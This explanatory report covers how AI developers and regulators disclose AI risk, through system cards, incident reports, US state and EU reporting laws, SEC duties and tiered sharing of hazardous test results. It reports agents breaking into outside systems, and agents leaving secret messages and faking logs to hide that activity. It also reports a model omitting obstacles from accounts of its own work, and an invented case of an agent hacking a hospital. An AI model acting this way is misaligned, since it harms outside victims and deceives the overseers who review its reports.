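# How AI developers and governments tell the public about dangerous AI, and what happens when the news leaks

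## Who tells the public about AI risk, and through which documents

Companies that build advanced AI usually learn of a dangerous ability, a failed safety test or an accident before anyone else does. At any given moment, only these companies can use their strongest models, so outsiders cannot test them. The public, lawmakers and investors therefore learn about the danger largely from what the companies choose to publish, what the law requires them to hand over, and what leaks.

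A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained and is testing or using, but has not offered to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to insiders interviewed in Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Outsiders can sometimes check what such a model produces. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a proof-checking program, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. But verifying one proof does not show that the model is safe, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas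 demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out.

A model can also do harm without ever going on sale. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as coding or AI research, whether or not the public can use it too. Earlier writers mostly used the term only for models that nobody outside the company could use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, dropped that condition because a publicly sold model may also write its developer's training code or run its safety tests. They concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models as long as nobody outside can check, but they think the temptation is weak because regulators can later hold the company to what it wrote. Limited release falls between internal use and general sale, and means giving a model to selected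 users, such as security teams, before or instead of the public.

### Who speaks, and what they know

Developers know the most about the risks of their models because they have the test results, the logs of what the models did and the plans for the next one. They also have the most to gain or lose. A warning can put off customers and attract regulators, but it can also advertise how strong the product is. In early September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two announcements. OpenAI cautioned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, while Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Anthropic was then close to publishing the prospectus for its share listing and OpenAI was further from publishing its own, which is consistent with a commercial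 motive but doesn't prove one.

Employees see the tests more closely, though each sees only part of the company. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making a model behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon also claimed that executives tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private. Only an insider could know that, so outsiders can hardly check it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected danger or wrongdoing to a manager, a regulator, the press or the public. Whistleblowers may lose their careers and, where the employer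 pays partly in shares, a good deal of money.

Government testing institutes also have some first-hand knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found weaknesses and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. An institute that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

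Ministers mostly repeat what officials and companies have told them, and they have policies to defend. In June 2026, just after Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, posted that his department had been right to throw the company out of its building three months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides had clashed over military use of Claude, so his post is better evidence of that dispute than of any danger in the model. Legislators are even further from the evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said when the insiders' fears reached the press in November that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees".

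Independent evaluators test models without building or governing them. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers decide how much evaluators can see, and could plausibly decline to invite them back after a harsh verdict.

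Critics rely almost entirely on what others publish. They have reputation, influence and sometimes funding at stake, and the better ones disclose this. In 2025 the news site Transformer published *We need to know what's happening with AI*, which called for more openness. The article disclosed that the site's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose AI safety officer the article quoted, and that the author's partner worked at Google DeepMind. It also quoted Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who summed up the critics' complaint by saying that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

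Journalists rely on their sources and on publicly available information. They have an incentive to publish exclusives, and probably a stronger one when the story is frightening. They also uncover information that companies chose not to disclose. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The company replied that the activity did not amount to a security incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

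### The documents and channels

A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy defines in advance the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* told the public that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

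*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly high standard cannot be the only reason for the low scores. Much of the weakness came from phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its commitments, even on steps as serious as pausing development. Stelling and her colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded what companies wrote, which can be better or worse than what they do.

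A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and reported in its system card that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the company's first public model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reported unflattering results, including that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing its own work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He gave OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement result but doubted that its precautions would be enough "if it mattered most".

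The numbers in a card are only as reliable as the testing behind them. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and weak elicitation understates the danger. OpenAI noted in the same card that the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is another reason to be cautious about reassuring scores. Developers also tend to publish cards with a release or after it, and may never publish one for a model they don't sell. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before its safety results, and OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, as Transformer complained.

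*Risk reports* can fill part of that gap, because a developer or evaluator can write one without waiting for a release. The author explains how a model, or a company's use of its models, could cause serious harm and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. For a report in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe the result as the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies.

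*Incident reports* describe events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what it was authorised to do. Self-disclosure is an organisation's announcement of its own bad news before anyone else reports it. On 16 September 2026, two months after its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, along with rules for reporting more. The earliest case dated from October 2025. OpenAI warned that the six reports did not cover every known case or show how often such behaviour occurs. It had also acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, CNA reported, so its record of self-disclosure is mixed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had no explicit standards for such disclosures.

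An *executive's essay* can contain almost anything, which makes it the loosest of the formats. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with a chart of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict the next piece of a text. The chart measures log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that AI companies normally guard such figures as trade secrets and that nobody has comparable ones from other laboratories. Pachocki used the chart to argue for an agreed limit on development across the industry, but the essay does not commit OpenAI to one. The figures are still useful to outsiders, and a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's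 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) called OpenAI's recent publications "amazingly valuable to the public". Seven months earlier, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) had described AI companies as growing less transparent as their models grew stronger. OpenAI's later publications are an exception to that description, though one company's conduct over one autumn does not overturn it.

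*Open letters* let many people speak at once. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July 2026, and Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) later gave the number as 1,386. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the means to regulate the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Senior figures signed too, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording.

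A *confidential filing* goes to a regulator but not to the public. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a quarterly summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause. The public rarely knows of a particular safety filing, but it does know of a financial one. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had "confidentially submitted" a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, the first step towards selling shares, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. A listing eventually makes private papers public, because the company must publish a prospectus that sets out the risks to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed in September how the lawyers would word a risk factor about ending civilisation. Anthropic did include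 one, listing "existential risks to humanity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

The last channel is the *press leak*, the release of unpublished information without the organisation's consent, whether by accident or on purpose. A leak in March 2026 revealed Mythos, an Anthropic model that had not yet been released. Leaked information reaches the public without the company's editing, and usually without the context readers need to judge it. Mills had more than two dozen sources, some inside the companies and some outside, and readers cannot tell how many of them had watched the tests themselves.

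### The conflict between silence and disclosure

Anyone who holds bad news about a model has reasons both to publish it and to keep quiet. Silence can leave people unprepared, since biosecurity experts cannot plan for a model that helps to make weapons if nobody tells them it exists. It also encourages leaks, because employees who believe their employer is hiding a danger have a motive to call a reporter. But disclosure has risks too. An information hazard is the risk that true information will spread and let someone cause harm, as when a company describes its monitoring in enough detail for an attacker to find the gaps. An attention hazard is an information hazard that comes from pointing people to a danger they might have overlooked, and even a vague announcement can create one. Rivals also read disclosures. Pachocki accepted that his chart would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and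 Charnock and colleagues fear that a company which reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own research could push others to speed up. They add that a company which must publish whatever it finds may stop looking so hard. Warnings can also alarm people who can do nothing useful with them.

A developer with bad news faces several choices, roughly in this order. It first has to establish what the law requires it to report to a regulator and how quickly. It then decides what it can publish and what must stay confidential, and how to describe a model's dangers with as much confidence as the tests support. Next, it decides how much to reveal about progress on unreleased models, and whether to announce a model it considers too risky to release, knowing that some people will call the announcement marketing. If an incident occurs, it must also decide what to report and when. If a document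 leaks or an employee speaks first, it has to respond to an account that someone else has already made public. Governments face similar choices about what they learn from companies and from their own tests, and both developers and governments must consider how markets, the public and lawmakers will react.

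## What the law makes developers report, to whom and how fast

In the United States, a developer's legal duty to report danger comes mostly from state law. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later and copy many of its definitions word for word. The European Union has its own rules, and a company that sells shares to the public also has duties to its investors. Under most of these laws, developers report accidents to officials, and the public sees little of that information.

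### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outside evaluators played. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. A large developer can therefore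 no longer lawfully release such a model and publish its safety results weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A report is required only when the developer offers the model to others, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

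A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. Only officials who need the summaries may read them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements late in its passage, according to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly.

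A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, so a requirement to summarise "any" assessment leaves a gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to skip assessments, or run weaker ones, if the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer to comply with a framework that covers risks from internal use, although the developer writes that framework itself.

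Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. The act lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
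- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a near miss may trigger neither deadline.

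Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without revealing the material itself, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The prohibition extends beyond official filings, so it could cover an interview or a blog post, but it doesn't require developers to say anything. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

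Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum was $10 million before the late amendments, according to the Assembly analysis. Private citizens cannot sue a developer for failing to report, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but the act lets certain employees sue over retaliation.

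### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's period begins when the developer "discovers" the incident, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigators finish. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

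In New York, developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must submit internal-use summaries quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule, and the office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's act allows officials to forward incident reports but doesn't mention forwarding the summaries. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General can also enforce some of the duties.

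Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it carries the same penalties, according to a summary by the software supplier Carahsoft. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Illinois also requires outside audits, though the details here come from the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one Pritzker signed. That version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An audit could show the public whether a company follows its own framework, which the confidential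 filings will not do.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission published an accompanying code of practice in July 2025 that explains this duty in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds companies either way. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model before they put it on the market. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model's capabilities and tendencies and how people use it, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office therefore learns about some internal uses that customers would never see.

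Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for incidents according to the harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment

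Until the incident is resolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European list of reportable incidents is broader than the American one because it includes serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear whether the European rules cover a model that a company has never put on the European market.

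### Federal law

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary. In July the law firm Crowell wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that federal legislation was unlikely in the near term and that the three states had in effect set a national standard.

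According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override the state laws and a court could strike them down. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Cal OES may let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own.

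### When a developer sells shares

A company that offers shares to the public files its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's public filing in the autumn of 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), based on an earlier version of the filing that was not yet public, reported that Anthropic had admitted its models may notice when it is testing them. The company called this "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. It added that some unexpected abilities may be discovered only after release, once they have caused serious incidents. These disclosures are more useful to outsiders than the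 warning about existential risks. The filing did not state how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

Companies list many risks partly as a legal precaution, because investors who lose money can sue over risks the company left out. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is, since they would have had good reason to include it even if they thought the probability was quite low.

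Once a company's shares are registered, its duties depend on whether information is *material*, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, US courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. Listed companies must publish material information when a specific rule requires it, but they do not have to publish every material fact as soon as they learn it. They also may not mislead investors with half-truths.

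A company can mislead investors in this way by warning that something "could" happen after it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a shareholder suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had pointed investors to a general warning about security flaws after its staff had found one in the Google+ social network. An AI developer with an undisclosed breakout would have a similar problem if its filings described breakouts only as a possibility. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. Citing these incidents makes the prospectus less likely to mislead investors in this way.

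A listed company must make a public filing within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The SEC wrote this rule for attacks that endanger a company's own systems and data, so an attack by a company's AI agents on somebody else may fall outside it. If the victim is also listed, it may have to file instead.

The SEC's Regulation FD prohibits *selective disclosure*, which means giving material information to some investors before others. If an executive deliberately tells a fund manager something material about an unreleased model, the company must make it public at the same time. If the executive reveals it by accident, the company generally has 24 hours to make it public, or until the stock market next opens if that is later. The rule does not apply to confidential reports to Cal OES or the AI Office, or to conversations with people who have agreed to keep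 the information secret.

### The duties and their deadlines

| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new frontier model (California, New York, Illinois) | Before or at release | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Material change to a safety framework (same three states) | 30 days | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (same three states) | Every three months, or another accepted schedule | Cal OES; New York's new office; Illinois's emergency agency | No |
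| Critical safety incident, California | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES | No, only anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| Critical safety incident, New York | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| Critical safety incident, Illinois | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency agency and Attorney General | No, only anonymised yearly totals, by January 2029 |
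| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury (all three states) | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Not under these laws |
| Yearly audit, Illinois, from 2028 | 30 days after the developer receives it | Developer's website, emergency agency and Attorney General | Yes, with redactions |
| New model on the EU market | Before it goes on the market | EU AI Office | Not in full |
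| Serious incident, EU code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
| Public sale of shares | Before the sale | SEC | Yes |
| Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | 4 business days after the company judges it material | SEC | Yes |
| Material information given to selected investors | At once if deliberate; about 24 hours if accidental | All investors | Yes |

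An invented case shows how the deadlines apply. Larkfield, a large developer listed on a US exchange, has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, one of its engineers finds that an agent, running on a model the company also sells, has abandoned its coding work and broken into the computers of a hospital group with sites in Illinois and Ireland. One patient has been injured because doctors could not open her records, and others are in danger. Within the hour, Larkfield accepts that it has lost control of the agent.

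- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, it must alert the police or another suitable authority.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, it must report to New York's office and to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General.
- By Saturday 6 March, it owes the EU AI Office an initial report on a cyberattack. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, that report would have been due on Wednesday 3 March.
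- By Tuesday 9 March, it must make a public filing with the SEC, provided that the rule on cybersecurity incidents applies and the company judged the event material on 3 March.
- By Tuesday 16 March, it must report to Cal OES.
- By Saturday 3 April, if it filed in Europe on 6 March and the matter is still open, it owes the AI Office an update.

Only the SEC filing would be public, and Larkfield might argue that it doesn't have to file one. If it didn't file, the first official public notice would be the yearly reports that California and New York are due to publish around 1 January 2028, ten months after the injury, and neither would name the company. The hospital, the patient's family or the police would probably speak publicly much sooner.

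If the agent had copied confidential files but hurt nobody, probably none of the three state deadlines would apply, though the European one might. If Larkfield, the hospital group and the authorities kept quiet, the public might never find out.

### Enforcement so far, and the argument over the gaps

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed its role in the attack.

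Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but it was unclear from the public account whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The attack happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because one such attack falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

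Later evidence strengthened part of the case for reporting. In late August, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. These findings, which appeared after Snow's statement, look much more like deception than the evidence Arnold and Llerena had. They don't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, and a company deciding within 15 days might not have known about the messages or the faked logs.

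None of this coverage mentions a penalty under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said of the act, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack, but he may rely on powers outside SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, describes a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments in return for his clearance of its restructuring. Bonta also said he was watching the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, but he did not list SB 53.

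Critics want developers to report before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a report when an event would change the government's understanding of the risk, for example by revealing an unexpected ability or a security failure. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because a short and plain statement would leave out most of what officials need to know, such as how long the developer took to notice the breach and when it warned the victim. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

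One argument for narrow reporting duties is that officials can read only so many reports. Charnock and colleagues also fear that broad duties may discourage companies from looking for problems. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Newsom's office added that lawmakers had designed the act so that they could update it. Some opponents of SB 1047, including Representative Ro Khanna, still think the federal government should do the regulating. To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena propose a brief notice at first and a fuller report later. They would let companies report most events periodically and set rapid deadlines only for the most severe. This seems a reasonable compromise, though the public would wait just as long unless the state also published more.

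OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposes that developers monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could both get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An agent that broke into a company but could reach nothing confidential might therefore not be covered. Monitoring is also a separate duty from reporting, and the wording Engadget quotes does not specify whom a developer would have to tell or how soon.

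*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, defends the act as a way to gather evidence before governments regulate further. It concedes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to the study have since taken jobs at Cal OES, which receives the reports, and at Anthropic and OpenAI, which send them, so some will now work on this problem there.

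## Sorting what can be published from what must stay confidential

The laws set a minimum for what a developer must publish and let it redact the hazardous parts. Beyond that minimum, the developer has to decide whether each test result should go to everyone, a group of experts, or almost nobody outside the company.

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" and sorted these hazards into types. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) begins with the *data hazard*, in which specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. A developer can usually deal with this hazard by leaving out the details.

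An *idea hazard* is harder to redact. The general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work those out. Bostrom's example is the idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction. Demonstrating that something is possible can also help others achieve it, since they then know their effort won't be wasted. A developer that announces a new dangerous ability in its model therefore tells rivals and hostile states that the ability is within reach, however few details it gives.

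An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for the best one. Bostrom argues that if defenders publicly concentrate on viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore only a partial defence of publishing it.

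Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom points to *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that usually reports its biology results and suddenly stops could likewise draw attention to what it is withholding, so it is safer to decide what to withhold before the results come in.

Bostrom deliberately did not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. Almost any fact about a powerful model carries some hazard, so a hazard alone doesn't justify keeping the fact secret.

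### Three tiers for biological safety tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, has applied these ideas to tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Its guidelines, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, came out of expert discussions and reflect member companies' early thinking.

Tier 1 is for the public. The developer publishes the research question, the broad field of biology, the type of test, who took part, which models it tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. It reports results on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in full, and gives one sample question with anything hazardous removed, such as the name of a virus. If people also took the test, it reports their scores, because a model's score means little without a human score to compare it with.

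Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, vetted researchers, key suppliers and other developers. They see complete threat models (accounts of how an attacker could cause harm) and detailed methods and interpretations of the results. The Forum also puts elicitation methods in this tier, but its experts disagreed, and many wanted developers to publish them because outsiders need them to interpret a score. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing rough measures, such as the number of hours testers spent, and keeping the techniques within the network.

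Tier 3 covers specific ways to make a model produce hazardous information, the data that made it better at biology, and private test sets. Only those who can act on these details should see them, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. The Forum would let knowledge of a weakness spread more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, members of a trusted network may learn that some model has a weakness, but not which model or how to exploit it.

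The Forum lists 18 kinds of information and says that whether eight of them can be published depends on the test results. A model's name, for example, is harmless in a report that finds no danger. But if the test shows that the model gives useful advice on weapons and that its safeguards fail, attackers could learn from the name which model to use. The Forum isn't entirely consistent about names. In one passage it favours naming any model that is already public, so that outside experts can help fix it, and in another it advises against publishing the name if the weakness could seriously increase the risk.

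The public may learn little more than the overall level of risk when a model crosses a capability threshold. Some experts want developers to publish more than usual when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. Under these rules, the public gets the least detail about the most dangerous models. A company that publishes only a risk level therefore hints at what it found.

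### Reporting to governments and rivals

The idea of sending different facts to different recipients goes back at least to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which covered frontier risks in general. Under its scheme, developers would tell only governments how they train their models, including the data and computing power they use. They would report test results, safeguards, accidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities to governments, independent experts and other developers.

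A developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join.

The Forum's strictest tier is largely for dangerous details, while Kolt and colleagues keep their narrowest channel for commercially sensitive ones. They would have developers share evidence of a dangerous ability with competitors, who may be about to build a model with the same ability. But they allow a developer to send the most sensitive evidence to only some government agencies. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would have been one of the reporting companies.

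Kolt and colleagues expect companies to worry about their reputations, so they suggest removing the developer's name from reports to rivals and outside experts, though governments would always see it. They concede that readers may still guess the name from the tests the company ran. Before receiving any reports, a government agency would need good information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, because an agency that cannot keep them secret would add to the hazard.

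Vetting a trusted network takes work. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has three tiers of access to its strongest models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The company reserves the least restricted tier for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and vets each member with the US government.

### Five questions to ask about each item

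Taken together, this work suggests five questions for a developer to ask about each thing it might publish.

1. Who could misuse it? The answer should be a type of person with particular means, such as an amateur, a criminal gang or a state laboratory. A general idea may be worthless to the amateur and quite sufficient for the laboratory.
2. What would it add to what they already know? If textbooks already contain the information, the remaining danger is that the developer would be pointing to it.
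3. Who needs it to defend themselves? The people who maintain a faulty program need to know exactly what is wrong. The program's users mostly need to know that an update is urgent.
4. Would a summary help the defenders without helping the attackers? If so, the developer can publish the summary and send the details privately.
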